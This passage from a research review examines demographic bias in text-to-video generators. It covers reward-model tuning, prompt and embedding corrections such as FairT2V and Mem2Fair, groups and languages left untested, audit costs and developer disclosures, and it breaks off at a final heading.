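For ethnicity, the average clip rose from about 14 matching frames out of 16 to about 15. Cai and colleagues conclude that tuning can make a generator "better at being biased". In their view, a stereotype looks more natural when it stays consistent from frame to frame than when it flickers, and viewers are less likely to dismiss it as a fault.

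That may be true of viewers, but the stability scores can't show it, because a stable clip of a female mechanic would raise the score as much as a stable clip of a male one. Gender labels became steadier after all three kinds of tuning, including the two that made the gender balance more even. Ethnicity labels also became steadier, although the White share hardly changed. A simpler explanation is that tuning gave the clips clearer faces and fewer glitches, which made the people easier to label.

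An auditor could test whether tuning entrenches stereotypes by calculating stability separately for clips that follow a stereotype and clips that go against it. If tuning does entrench them, stability should rise more in the first set. The auditor could also measure the stability of something unrelated to social groups, such as the colour of a shirt. If that rose by a similar amount, better video would be enough to explain the increase. Finding out whether a stable stereotype influences people more than a flickering one would require showing both kinds of clip to viewers.

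### What work on still images adds

Research on image reward models offers a possible reason why HPSv2.1 and PickScore moved the generator towards women. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real faces, people tended to give higher ranks to those they found more attractive, even when told to judge only image quality.

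Reward models show the same tendency. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 features of face images one at a time, and attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the scores from both reward models, PickScore (0.64) and HPSv2.1 (0.68). For PickScore, youth came second and lipstick was in the top five. The researchers then tuned one image generator with HPSv2.1 and another with PickScore, and the faces from both became noticeably younger and more female.

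This agrees with the fall in the share of men in the clips and suggests that the change may come more from a preference for a certain look than from a preference for women as such. In these tests, "attractive" means what the annotators of one celebrity photo collection labeled attractive, so the edits may also have made faces more feminine. Cai and colleagues did not record age or attractiveness, so their tuned generator may have become more balanced in gender while showing a narrower range of women.

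Cai and colleagues call PickScore's output the most demographically equitable of the three, but Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, found that it sexualised women more than any other reward model they tested. When they used PickScore to adjust the starting noise of individual images, the share of images that a classifier marked as unsafe for work rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Counting who appears would miss such a change, and nobody has reported a similar test on tuned video.

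The image results on race conflict with the video results. Abdel Magid and colleagues started from noise that produced, for example, a Black doctor when the prompt asked only for a doctor. They then optimised the noise for a higher score. With HPS, 89.2% of the images of people who weren't White changed to show people who looked White, compared with 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. HPS and ImageReward also ranked White people highest in sets of otherwise similar pictures, even for negative prompts such as "dishonest".

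If tuning had affected video in the same way, only about five of VCM-VC2's 46 clips of people who weren't White would have remained. There were 30 after tuning with HPSv2.1 and 56 after tuning with HPSv2.0.

The image test is much more forceful because it optimises each picture separately, whereas the video researchers tuned the whole generator for 200 steps. It also starts from unusual noise that the researchers had to search for, so some images may have drifted back to the generator's White default. Drift can't be the whole explanation, because images mostly kept their original race label when the researchers optimised for a lower score. A longer tuning run on a video generator that starts with a more even mix of people would be a better test, since VCM-VC2 had few people left to replace.

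### Newer reward models and newer generators

Some reward models for video include fairness as a criterion. Tong and colleagues had people rate pairs of clips on five aspects, including bias and fairness, and trained a reward model on the ratings. When they tuned VideoCrafter-2 with it, human ratings rose from 56.3 to 69.9 for quality and from 68.8 to 79.2 for how well the clips matched the prompt. They did not report whether tuning changed who appeared in the clips.

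The fairness part of the model has also had little testing. It agreed with human judgements of which clip was fairer in 69.23% of cases, which is nine out of 13. Several other models tested also have scores that are multiples of one thirteenth, so the test probably contained about 13 pairs of clips. Nine out of 13 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 39% to 91%. *FIRM-Video* (2026), a newer reward model, uses the same benchmark but reports results for only three of the five aspects, leaving out bias and fairness.

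These video experiments used old generators: ModelScope (2023), VideoCrafter-2 (2024) and T2V-Turbo (2024). The preference for attractive faces has persisted, since Mannering and colleagues also found it in HPSv3, a successor to the models that Cai and colleagues used. An outside auditor can't run the before-and-after comparison on current products such as Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 without a copy of the generator from before its tuning.

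## Can prompts or changes to the text encoding correct the skew?

Naming a gender in the prompt is the most dependable correction tried on video generators. If half of the prompts ask for "a female CEO" and half for "a male CEO", a generator that follows its prompts will show equal numbers of women and men. General requests to avoid stereotypes have less predictable effects. A third approach changes the prompt's embedding rather than its wording. It greatly reduced the skew in one test on Open-Sora, but related methods barely helped on a newer generator. None of the three approaches requires retraining the generator, unlike tuning with counter-biased reward models.

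### Naming a gender or hinting at one

When Nadeem and colleagues named a gender in prompts to Sora, such as "A male nurse" or "A muscular female person", the clips showed that gender, though they give no counts. Zhong and colleagues ran a larger check on Open-Sora, with 100 "male" and 100 "female" clips for each of four jobs, and the people consistently matched the gender in the prompt. Other generators may follow such prompts less reliably, as with the image generator that produced only men for "a woman mover".

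Nadeem and colleagues tested the hint with the prompt "A CEO working. It could be male or female", and all ten clips showed men. A balanced generator would produce ten clips of men about once in a thousand tries, so the hint clearly did not produce an even split. But if the hint had lowered the share of men to 75%, all ten clips would still show men about 6% of the time. The hint also allows either gender but doesn't ask for a mix. Nadeem and colleagues conclude that indirect strategies alone cannot overcome the stereotype, but the one prompt they report is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

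### Asking Sora to avoid stereotypes

Asking Sora directly to avoid bias and stereotypes changed its clips. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* took an instruction that Ganguli and colleagues had tested on language models and appended it to the prompts for 17 occupations and 7 awards. One version read "Please ensure that your response is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes," and the other replaced "response" with "output". The test used 30 new clips per set, or 1,440 in total.

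In the table, positive scores lean towards men or European Americans, and negative scores lean towards women or African Americans.

| Clips | Score before | Score with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| White-associated jobs, race | 0.93 on average | between −0.2 and 0.2 |
| Black-associated jobs, race | 0.27 on average | below zero for janitors, postal workers and security guards |
| Male-associated jobs, gender | mostly positive | between −0.2 and 0.2 |
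| Female-associated jobs, gender | negative | still below −0.2, and further from zero for nurses and elementary school teachers |
| Nobel Peace Prize, gender | −0.10 | −0.23 ("response") and −0.26 ("output") |

The researchers say the scores shrank in magnitude overall, but it is more precise to say that they shifted towards women and African Americans. That shift brings a score closer to zero if it starts well above zero, and further from zero if it is already negative. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), a test of five image generators on five occupations, found a similar range of results, from more diverse pictures to overcorrection.

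Some of the smaller shifts could be chance. With 30 clips, a score near zero has a standard error of about 0.18, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 0.26. The shifts for the Peace Prize were only 0.13 and 0.16. Chance could also explain why "output" significantly reduced the race scores of the awards and "response" did not, so this result doesn't establish a difference between the two words.

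A score near zero also doesn't mean an even split between men and women. Sora's doctors scored near zero even though almost all of them were male. The scores for male-associated jobs could therefore fall in the neutral range while the clips still showed mostly men.

### Janitors and postal workers

The researchers warn that the instruction can make bias worse. Their main example is that janitors and postal workers, jobs they describe as already associated with a marginalised group, became more associated with Black people. That association exists as a stereotype, but before the instruction, Sora's clips of all five jobs stereotypically associated with Black people leaned towards European Americans. Afterwards, the clips of at least three of the five leaned the other way.

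Whether this is harmful depends on the standard of comparison. Suppose the clips showed 20 White and 10 Black janitors before the instruction, and 12 White and 18 Black janitors afterwards. The White share falls from 67% to 40%, closer to an equal split. But among White and Black janitors in the United States, about 77% are White, so the change moves the clips much further from the workforce.

Stereotypes concern differences between jobs, and those differences remain if the instruction makes lawyers and janitors appear Black more often by the same amount. Before the instruction, White-associated jobs scored 0.66 higher on average than Black-associated ones. Afterwards, the White-associated jobs were near zero and at least some of the Black-associated ones were below it, so some gap probably remained. This supports the paper's broader point that the instruction may shift stereotypes without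 removing them, but it doesn't show that the stereotype of the Black janitor grew stronger relative to other jobs.

The evidence that the instruction made the results worse is stronger for gender. Clips of nurses and elementary school teachers already skewed towards women, and the instruction increased that skew, moving the clips further from equal association.

### Naming at random and keeping count

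A company can't expect every user to name a gender, but its software can add one to the prompt. This requires a target distribution. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), a study of image generators, makes the choice of target explicit by having users declare the distribution they want, and divides the prompts among demographic variants in those proportions.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mem2Fair*, add a running count. When a prompt leaves gender open and the target is an even split, their program works as follows:

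1. A small language model identifies the occupation, and the program looks up who appeared in earlier clips of it.
2. If one gender makes up more than 60% of those clips, the program picks the other. Otherwise it picks at random.
3. The language model writes the chosen gender into the prompt, so "a doctor" becomes "a female doctor".
4. A face classifier, DeepFace, labels the finished clip, and the program adds that label to the count.

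They tested 50 occupations with eight clips each on the open generator Wan 2.2 and two commercial ones. Their scores convert into the share of whichever gender was more common:

| Generator | Prompts | All clips together | Average within each job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | unchanged | 83% | 88% |
| Wan 2.2 | gender named at random | 62% | below 74% |
| Wan 2.2 | gender named with a count | 54% | 55% |
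| Seedance 2.0 | unchanged | 71% | 80% |
| Seedance 2.0 | gender named with a count | 53% | 53% |
| Kling v2.6 | unchanged | 94% | 94% |
| Kling v2.6 | gender named with a count | 57% | 57% |

The two figures for unmodified Kling are equal, which can happen only if no occupation skewed toward the other gender. The same gender was apparently in the majority for nearly all 50 occupations, including nurses if they were on the list.

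Most of the reduction in skew on Wan came from random naming. The remaining skew suggests that the generator didn't always produce the gender named in the prompt. If all the errors ran in one direction, about 24% of the prompts for the less common gender either produced the other one or produced clips that DeepFace misread. Choosing the gender by count compensates by requesting the less common one more often. It also reduces imbalances due to chance. With eight clips per job, random naming would give the more common gender in each job an average share of 64%, even if the generator always followed the prompt.

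Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how far a job's shares can drift from the acceptable range, but the limit is loose for small samples, so the measured results are more informative. Even if the generator follows every prompt perfectly, the limit allows a typical imbalance of about 95% to 5% after eight clips and about 70% to 30% after 100.

A bigger concern is that DeepFace appears to supply both the feedback and the final scores. If it misclassified 20% of women as men but no men as women, the program would keep requesting women until women made up 62.5% of the people shown, and DeepFace's scores would show a perfect balance. Human labels on a sample of clips would reveal such an error.

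The method also did less well on 25 occupations outside the original list, where the more common gender made up 65% of all clips. The drop is surprising because the method involves no training, but the language model matches prompts to a fixed list of occupations and may have matched some new jobs to the wrong ones. Quality fell slightly on the original 50, with the average of three quality scores going from 0.907 to 0.898. Any such system must also recognise prompts about particular historical groups, or it will add false diversity to them.

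### Does the skew start in the text encoder?

Zhong and colleagues argue that the skew comes mainly from the text encoder, before the generator has drawn anything. They measure this with a gender-leaning score, calculated for 16 occupations:

1. They encode neutral prompts, such as "A nurse is writing a report", and the same prompts with "male" or "female" added. This gives three embeddings per occupation: n (neutral), m (male) and f (female).
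2. They calculate a bias index, n·m − n·f, where the dot stands for similarity. A positive index means that the neutral prompt is closer to the male version.
3. The direction from f to m is the occupation's gender direction. They average these directions over all 16 occupations, giving more weight to those with a larger bias index. The result is a common gender axis, g.
4. The score is n·g, or how far the neutral embedding points along that axis.

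They then compared the scores with their neutral-prompt clips for four of the occupations. The scores leaned male for CEOs and doctors, whose clips showed mostly men, and female for nurses and teachers, whose clips showed mostly women.

The match is weak evidence about the cause, because any part of the model that had learned the same stereotypes would produce it. The denoising network was trained on captioned videos, and if most of the nurses in those videos were women, it would generate female nurses regardless of the encoder. Generating clips for the other 12 occupations would test the correlation better, but would not show whether the encoder or the denoising network caused the skew.

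It is also unclear which version of Open-Sora Zhong and colleagues tested, and therefore which training data to examine. They cite *Open-Sora* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which describes version 1.2. That version has only a T5 encoder, but Zhong and colleagues correct both CLIP and T5, which fits *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025). Version 1.2 started from the image generator PixArt and trained on about 30 million video clips and 3 million images, while version 2.0 started from Flux, another image generator, and trained on up to 70 million clips. In either case, the skew could come from the image generator, the videos or the captions.

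Changing the embedding changes who appears, as the results below show, but this does not establish that the skew began in the text encoder. Adding "female" to a prompt also changes who appears, even if the user's original wording did not cause the skew. A better test would give the network an embedding equally close to those of the male and female prompts. If the clips still showed mostly men, the network would be adding a skew of its own. *LightFair* (2025) reports that in the image generator Stable Diffusion, the encoder introduces bias and the network amplifies it.

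The measurement may depend on the wording. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) also compares neutral occupation prompts with gendered ones in CLIP. "Teacher" has a similarity of 0.962 to its male version and 0.947 to its female version, the same scores as "doctor". "Librarian" is also closer to its male version, although about 89% of US librarians are women. The result for "teacher" can't easily explain why Open-Sora showed mostly female teachers.

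Part of the skew in newer systems may come from a hidden system prompt. Some image generators encode text with a language model and give it default instructions for interpreting the user's words. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) reports that removing these instructions reduced the gender associations in the embeddings. An auditor could run the same test on a video generator with a similar encoder.

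### Rotating the prompt's embedding

Zhong and colleagues propose a correction, FairT2V, that replaces the embedding of a neutral prompt with one that lies between the embeddings of two gendered prompts. They scale all embeddings to length 1, so each is a point on a sphere and the distance between two of them is an angle.

1. Encode the neutral prompt and two anchors, such as "A male CEO is working" and "A female CEO is working". One anchor names the gender that is more common in the job (the majority anchor), and the other names the less common one (the minority anchor).
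2. Measure the angle θ between the anchors, and the angles δ_maj and δ_min from the neutral prompt to each of them.
3. Calculate a position λ on the arc through the anchors. At λ = 0 the new embedding is the minority anchor, at λ = 1 it is the majority anchor, and at λ = 0.5 it is halfway between them.
4. Use the new embedding for the early denoising steps, then switch back to the original.

The formulas for the third step are:

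λ = δ_maj / (δ_maj + δ_min)

new embedding = [sin(λθ) × majority anchor + sin((1 − λ)θ) × minority anchor] / sin θ

Suppose the anchors are 20 degrees apart, and the embedding of "A CEO is working" lies 10 degrees from the male anchor and 14 from the female one. Then λ is 10/24, or about 0.42. The new embedding lies 8.3 degrees from the female anchor and 11.7 from the male one, so it leans slightly towards women to offset the original lean towards men.

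When the neutral prompt is closer to the minority anchor, the published rule makes λ negative, which strengthens the lean it should correct. If the two angles in the example were reversed, λ would be about −0.58, and the new embedding would lie 11.7 degrees beyond the minority anchor. A tiny change in the angles around the midpoint would make λ jump from 0.5 to −0.5. The code may handle such prompts differently. If it doesn't, the prompt "teacher" is at risk, since most teachers are women but "teacher" may lie closer to "male teacher".

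The switch back to the original embedding exists to protect quality. Early steps settle the outline and identity of the person, while later ones refine the details, and Zhong and colleagues found that using the new embedding throughout could cause flicker. They set the switching point with this formula:

last corrected step = total steps × sigmoid(1 − cosine similarity of the old and new embeddings)

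The sigmoid function maps 0 to 0.5 and rises slowly from there. With 50 steps, the correction therefore always lasts at least 25 steps, and a rotation of 20 degrees extends it only to step 26. Although the schedule is designed to adapt to the rotation, for small rotations it corrects roughly the first half of the steps.

### Results on Open-Sora

Zhong and colleagues compared FairT2V with two methods from image generation, using 60 clips per job. FairDiff, as they implemented it, adds "male person" or "female person" to the prompt at random. *FairImagen* (2025) leaves the prompt unchanged and removes some of the group-specific information from its embedding.

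The table shows the share of the more common gender, calculated from the reported fair ratios. In each cell, the first figure comes from human labels and the second from Gemini's automatic labels.

| Job | Unmodified | FairDiff | FairImagen | FairT2V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 100% / 94% | 58% / 64% | 100% / 95% | 78% / 73% |
| Doctor | 96% / 91% | about 50% / 54% | 91% / 92% | 68% / 70% |
| Nurse | 99% / 98% | 61% / 56% | 97% / 96% | 71% / 67% |
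| Teacher | 63% / 62% | 56% / 76% | 62% / 87% | 62% / 70% |

Annotators saw only men in the unmodified CEO clips, while the automatic labels showed less skew. FairT2V reduced the skew for CEOs, doctors and nurses by 20 to 30 percentage points under both sets of labels. Random naming reduced it further in all three jobs. FairImagen had almost no effect, although its developers report results comparable to a prompt-based method on image generators.

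Zhong and colleagues say that FairDiff over-corrected the gender split for teachers, which was already balanced, while FairT2V avoided making it worse. But FairT2V's automatic score also rose, from 0.007 to 0.021, which means the majority gender's share went from about 62% to 70%. With 60 clips, that rise could be due to chance. By the human labels, neither method made the split worse, and FairDiff came closest to even.

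The main argument for FairT2V is therefore quality. For all four jobs, its clips scored higher than those of FairDiff and the unmodified generator on FAST-VQA, an automatic measure of visual quality. The clearest drawback was that clips of nurses matched their prompt less well. Their CLIP score fell from 0.293 to 0.276, the lowest of the four versions. In a user study with 24 participants per task, people most often ranked FairT2V first for quality, but they compared it only with the two other corrections.

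FairT2V also scored better on Fréchet Video Distance, which measures how much a set of clips differs from a reference set. For nurses, FairDiff's distance was 51% larger than FairT2V's. The unmodified clips have no score, apparently because they are the reference set. If so, a method scores worse for changing who appears, for example by adding women when every CEO in the reference set is a man. This can't fully explain FairT2V's better score, because FairImagen changed the gender balance least and still had a larger distance.

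FairDiff's wording may also have lowered the quality of its clips. "Female person" is an odd addition to "A nurse is working", and Chen and colleagues lost little quality when they used phrases such as "a female doctor". Zhong and colleagues had already made clips from similarly natural prompts to check that Open-Sora followed them. Scoring those clips for quality would have been a fairer test of naming the gender in the prompt.

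### Other encoders and generators

All those FairT2V results come from correcting the CLIP encoder. Zhong and colleagues also tried correcting T5, alone and together with CLIP. The table gives the average automatic fair ratio for each pair of jobs.

| Encoder corrected | CEOs and doctors | Nurses and teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.121 | 0.090 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| T5 | 0.122 | 0.147 |
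| Both | 0.122 | 0.144 |

The T5 correction may have had no effect on CEOs and doctors, since their scores hardly changed from those of the untreated generator. Zhong and colleagues instead interpret the high T5 scores as severe over-correction and report increases of 388% and 716%, but those percentages compare T5 with the corrected CLIP version.

If correcting T5 did nothing, correcting both encoders should have scored about as well as correcting CLIP alone, but the last row of the table suggests otherwise. Perhaps the T5 correction made most of the CEOs women, or perhaps it cancelled the CLIP correction and left most of them men. The fair ratio doesn't show which gender is overrepresented, so only the counts of each gender could distinguish these explanations.

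Chen and colleagues tested embedding corrections on another generator, Wan 2.2, but did not test FairT2V itself. Without correction, the more common gender made up an average of 88% of the clips for each job. FairImagen and LightFair, which both change the text embedding, lowered this to about 87%. FairGen, which changes the denoising process, raised it to 100%, so the clips for each job showed only one gender.

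## Which groups, languages and generators have not been tested?

Most audits of text-to-video generators count men and women, and many also count racial groups or skin tones. Few cover disability, religion or body size. Several audits tested products that their developers have since replaced or withdrawn. The table lists the audits and cultural tests covered so far. It has no column for language because the prompts these audits quote are all in English.

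| Audit | Generators | Groups | Clips | People per prompt | Motion, story or sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kondratyuk and colleagues | VideoPoet | Age, gender, skin tone | 2,448 | One | No |
| Huang and colleagues | VideoCrafter-0.9 and 2.0, ModelScope, LaVie, CogVideo, Show-1 | Gender, skin tone | 900 portraits per generator | One | No |
| WIRED | Early Sora | Gender, race, disability, body size | 250 | Unclear from summaries | Unclear from summaries |
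| Nadeem and colleagues | Sora | Gender | About 120 | One | No |
| Google's *Veo* | Veo 3 | Age, gender, skin tone | 2,240 | Not stated | No |
| Kapwing | Veo 3, Sora 2, Kling, Hailuo Minimax | Gender, race | Not stated | Up to 25 | No |
| Potter and colleagues | VideoCrafter2, CogVideoX-5B, Open-Sora 1.2, Vchitect-2.0, Luma, Pika, Nova Reel | Gender, race, age | Over 4,700 per generator | One | No |
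| Cai and colleagues | ModelScope, VideoCrafter-2 and tuned versions of both | Gender, ethnicity | 3,360 per generator | One | No |
| *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* | Sora | Men and women, Black and White Americans | 3,690 | One | No |
| Zhong and colleagues | Open-Sora | Gender | 400 from neutral prompts | One | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Wan 2.2, Seedance 2.0, Kling v2.6 | Gender | 400 per generator and method | One | No |
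| Park and colleagues | Sora 2 Pro, Veo 3.1 | Age, disability, occupation | 24 | Two | Story |
| Rani and colleagues | Wan 2.2, LTX-2, Veo 3.1 Fast | Ten countries | 2,943 each, but 288 for Veo | Varies | Gestures |
| Han and colleagues | LTX-2.3, Cosmos-Predict-2.5, HunyuanVideo-1.5, Wan-2.2, Kling-3.0, HappyHorse-1.0, Veo-3.1-Fast | Twelve countries | 1,000 prompts | Varies | Actions, sound |
| Li and colleagues | CogVideoX-5B | Three countries | 972 | One | Actions, scored from still frames |
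| The Markup | Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5, Hailuo 2.3 | Dances from several cultures | 36 | One | Dance steps |

### Groups that the labels leave out

Most of these audits sort everyone into men and women, so they cannot count non-binary people. Adding a third label would not solve this, because nobody can tell from appearance alone whether a generated person is non-binary. A more workable test would compare clips prompted with "a doctor" and "a non-binary doctor" and record what changes, such as the person's age, clothes or surroundings.

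The racial categories are also narrow. The classifier used by Potter and colleagues has no label for Latino or Middle Eastern people, and the Sora association audit covers only Black and White Americans. That audit's formula compares two groups at a time, so the paper suggests testing larger sets of groups in pairs. Seven groups make 21 pairs. With 21 independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about two in three, so an auditor would need a stricter threshold.

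The studies in the table cover religion only through customs. Rani and colleagues and Han and colleagues tested whether generators depict religious ceremonies correctly, but not whether they ever show a Muslim or a Sikh as a doctor. Social class has also been tested only indirectly. The VideoPoet prompts included social classes, but the developers labelled only age, gender and skin tone. Kapwing compared well-paid jobs with badly paid ones, and Park and colleagues compared an optometrist with a truck driver.

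Most of the evidence on older people consists of counts. Park and colleagues added one story, about whether a younger or an older designer has more new ideas. Google analysed age and gender together for Veo 3 because earlier generators had tended to give women younger faces, but it did not publish the results.

An audit of a rare group needs more clips than an audit of gender. If a generator showed a wheelchair user in 1% of its clips, an auditor would need about 300 clips for a 95% chance of seeing even one. Cai and colleagues made 420 neutral-prompt clips per generator, which is enough. Someone could relabel those clips for wheelchairs, white canes, headscarves or body size without generating more. The larger collection from Potter and colleagues would be less useful, because they prompted for a view of the face, which usually leaves a wheelchair out of the frame.

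### Disability in stills and in clips

Research on disability is further along for still images. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, asked SDXL and DALL·E 3 for a "photo of a person with a disability". They also asked for photos of a blind person, a deaf person and a person with mobility impairment, and made 100 images per prompt with each generator. They then used CLIP to measure which of the three specific sets the generic images resembled most. Each generic image gets a score for each category c:

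Δ(c) = similarity to images of c − average similarity to images of the other categories

Suppose a generic image has a similarity of 0.80 to the mobility images, 0.70 to the images of blind people and 0.66 to those of deaf people. Its score for mobility is 0.80 minus the average of the other two, 0.68, which gives 0.12. In the results, the generic images were closest to those of mobility impairment, especially for SDXL. This suggests both generators treat mobility impairment as the default disability.

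In a separate comparison of images of people with mental disorders, an automatic measure rated SDXL's images as more negative, while human evaluators found DALL·E 3's more negative. A video audit that relied on an automatic measure of mood could make the same mistake.

Tian and colleagues left disabilities without clear visual markers out of the similarity test because a still image can often suggest them only through atmosphere or setting. A video can show some of them directly, through a tremor or a stammer. It can also show whether a deaf character is signing or only waving their hands. CLIP embeddings averaged over frames would miss most of this, so an auditor would need people who know the disability, such as fluent signers, to judge the videos.

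*Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (2026) presents INCLUDE-BENCH, another benchmark for disability stereotypes, which also covers still images. On disability in video, the table contains only WIRED's observations of Sora and eight clips about a blind person and a nurse.

### Prompts in other languages

The Sora study covers only English prompts and Western cultural contexts, a limit stated in the paper. This limit matters even more for Kling, Hailuo, Seedance and Wan, which come from Chinese companies. Many of their users presumably write prompts in Chinese, and an audit in English may not describe the videos those users get.

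Evidence from still images suggests that the language of the prompt could greatly affect how often generators follow stereotypes. Park and colleagues prompted image generators in English and Korean. Across the four commercial ones, an average of 21% of photographs followed the stereotype with English prompts and 32% with Korean ones. Their published templates for video are in English.

Korean prompts produced fewer neutral pictures, but that explains only part of the increase. For three of the generators, the published rates can be converted into counts. Among their non-neutral photographs, 38 of 67 followed the stereotype in English (57%), compared with 67 of 87 in Korean (77%). For GPT-Image-2, the counts were 11 of 20 in English and 18 of 19 in Korean. If the stories also differed between the two languages, that could explain part of the gap. Repeating the video test with matched English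 and Korean stories would be an inexpensive next step.

Language also affects how well video generators follow instructions. *Can You Count to Nine?* (2025) tested whether they show the requested number of objects when prompted in English, Spanish and Chinese. Sora and Pika did best in English, most generators did worst in Spanish, and Dreamina did not accept Spanish prompts. An auditor working in Spanish would therefore have to check that the clips show the requested job before counting who is shown doing it.

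Spanish is also difficult because many job titles have a grammatical gender. "Un enfermero" is a male nurse and "una enfermera" a female one, so a direct translation of "a nurse" specifies a gender. Finnish and Turkish have no grammatical gender, which would make comparison with English easier. *SoS* (2026), a study of still images, includes both among its 13 languages besides English. Native speakers translated its 1,539 English prompts, which combine 171 cultures with a set of templates. No audit in the table does anything similar for video.

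### Photographs, edits and longer films

When a clip starts from a photograph, the user has already chosen who appears, so counting people by group reveals little. An auditor could instead give the generator matched photographs of a Black man and a White man, ask for "this person at work" with each, and compare the job, the clothes, the room and what the man does.

Google included image inputs in its small-scale tests of Veo 3. Its testers also checked whether similar scenes portrayed people differently depending on who was in them. They found that some terms were spuriously linked with particular demographic groups, but Google doesn't name the terms or the groups, or give separate results for input photographs.

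Filters could also treat people's photographs unequally. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), Sora rejects photographs of anyone its classifier labels as under 18. OpenAI acknowledges that such classifiers may systematically underestimate the age of people from certain racial groups. In its test, the classifier labeled 36 of 1,370 realistic adults as children, an error rate of 2.6%. The accuracy printed beside those counts, 99.28%, implies a lower rate. OpenAI doesn't break the errors down by race, so the card doesn't show whether adults in some groups have their photographs refused more often. An auditor could measure this by uploading photographs of adults and counting refusals by race, without judging any clips.

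Newer products also let users edit a clip through conversation. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash can generate up to 15 seconds of video and extend the clip to 30 seconds over several turns, according to a software directory's summary of Google's documentation (TrustList, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) lists keeping a video consistent throughout edits as a remaining difficulty.

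That creates a type of bias that single-prompt tests can't detect. An auditor could start with a clip of a Black female surgeon, change the lighting and the room over five turns, and check whether her perceived race or gender changes. Repeating this with a White male surgeon would show whether the generator preserves some people's appearance better than others'.

None of the audits in the table covers long films with several shots. The stories that Park and colleagues tested had two characters and one outcome each. A longer film would let an auditor measure who gets the close-ups, who speaks and who drops out of the plot. Even in short clips, the audits measure little about how people treat one another, apart from customs such as greetings. For example, two clips can show the same doctor and nurse, but the doctor may interrupt in only one of them. The sound scores of Han and colleagues don't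 compare the voices given to different groups.

### Generators that change or disappear

Six of the sixteen audits tested some version of Sora, and three tested nothing else, including the only audit to measure pleasantness. OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 and closed the app and website on 26 April 2026. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the scheduled closing date for the API. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) notes that Sora was using a lot of computing power when AI companies were short of it. OpenAI may bring Sora back, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*.

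Anyone rechecking those audits must now rely mainly on the original Sora clips. The pleasantness study has published code and data, so it is easier to revisit than a study that reports only percentages.

Google has kept its video service running but changed the model behind it. It published the first model card for Gemini Omni Flash in May 2026. By August, Google's *Gemini Omni Flash* documentation listed the preview version as shut down and version 1.1 as stable. Version 1.2 followed on 5 November. According to TrustList, requests for version 1.1 go automatically to version 1.2 from 3 December. An auditor who requested version 1.1 before and after that date would collect clips from two models under one name. Recording the date of every clip would at least let the auditor separate them.

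No audit in the table covers any version of Gemini Omni Flash. Other recent products have been only partly tested. Chen and colleagues counted men and women in clips from Seedance 2.0 and Kling v2.6, and Han and colleagues tested Kling 3.0, HappyHorse 1.0 and Veo 3.1 Fast on culture. None of the audits reports a count of racial groups for a commercial generator newer than the four Kapwing tested in October 2025.

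*VABench* suggests that Veo 3 and Seedance mostly show different groups because each developer's training data overrepresents its own region. Researchers could test whether this pattern holds across American and Chinese generators by giving several of each the same neutral prompts and counting the groups that appear. To find out whether training data causes the pattern, they would also need information about the data, which companies rarely publish.

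### Access and cost

The researchers who audited Sora had no programming interface, so they had to enter every prompt by hand. At two minutes per clip, 3,660 clips would take about 122 hours. This much manual work discourages other researchers from repeating an audit or running it in a second language.

Sora's editor also rewrote users' prompts, as Veo 2 does by default. According to OpenAI's 2024 card, a language model did the rewriting, which included "grounding people with specific attributes". OpenAI doesn't list the attributes, but it names prompt refinement as one of its ways of reducing bias. The rewriting may therefore have caused some of the skew that audits measured in Sora, or reduced it.

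Price is becoming a smaller obstacle. Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, announced a 30% price cut for Google's model. TrustList puts the new price at about $0.07 per second at a resolution of 720p, which allows a rough estimate for three designs:

| Design | Clips | Seconds per clip | Cost of generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main set of the Sora association audit | 3,660 | 5 | About $1,270 |
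| The same set with longer clips | 3,660 | 15 | About $3,800 |
| One clip for every *SoS* prompt in 14 languages | 21,546 | 5 | About $7,500 |

A funded research group could afford these sums, but they cover only one generator and no human labelling. Cost has already limited at least one audit, by Rani and colleagues. Generating video at 360p would cut the cost by about two thirds but make small or distant faces harder to label.

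### What developers disclose

OpenAI and Google have disclosed less about bias in their later video models. In the 2024 Sora system card, OpenAI acknowledged problems with body image and demographic representation, and warned that overcorrection can be equally harmful. External testers made more than 15,000 generations and gave feedback on bias and other issues, but OpenAI published none of their findings on bias.

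OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) omits even the acknowledgement and reports nothing about who appears in clips. It does report how well the company's filters block six kinds of prohibited content. For example, they caught 96.82% of unsafe output in the extremism and hate category. These figures don't measure whether ordinary clips show women as managers.

Google disclosed more for Veo 3, whose May 2025 model card reports the skew towards lighter skin and the spurious links between terms and groups, but gives no figures. *Veo 3.1 Lite* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the April 2026 card for a cheaper version, refers readers to the Veo 3 card and reports no decline in safety compared with Veo 3.1. The May 2026 card for Gemini Omni Flash describes safety testing in general terms and mentions varied training captions, but reports no findings on demographic bias.

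This comparison covers only two companies and the original versions of their cards. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists updates to the Veo 3 card in January 2026 and the Omni Flash card in August. Shorter disclosures don't prove that the companies test less, and Google may well have run its test of 140 professions on later models.

If Google published that test's label counts for each profession, outsiders could measure the skew against a standard of their choice and compare Veo 3 with the next model. Google also used the list of professions to check whether Veo 3 shows the person a user explicitly describes. Publishing the failure rate for each group would show whether users can work around the defaults.

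### Do skewed clips change what viewers believe?

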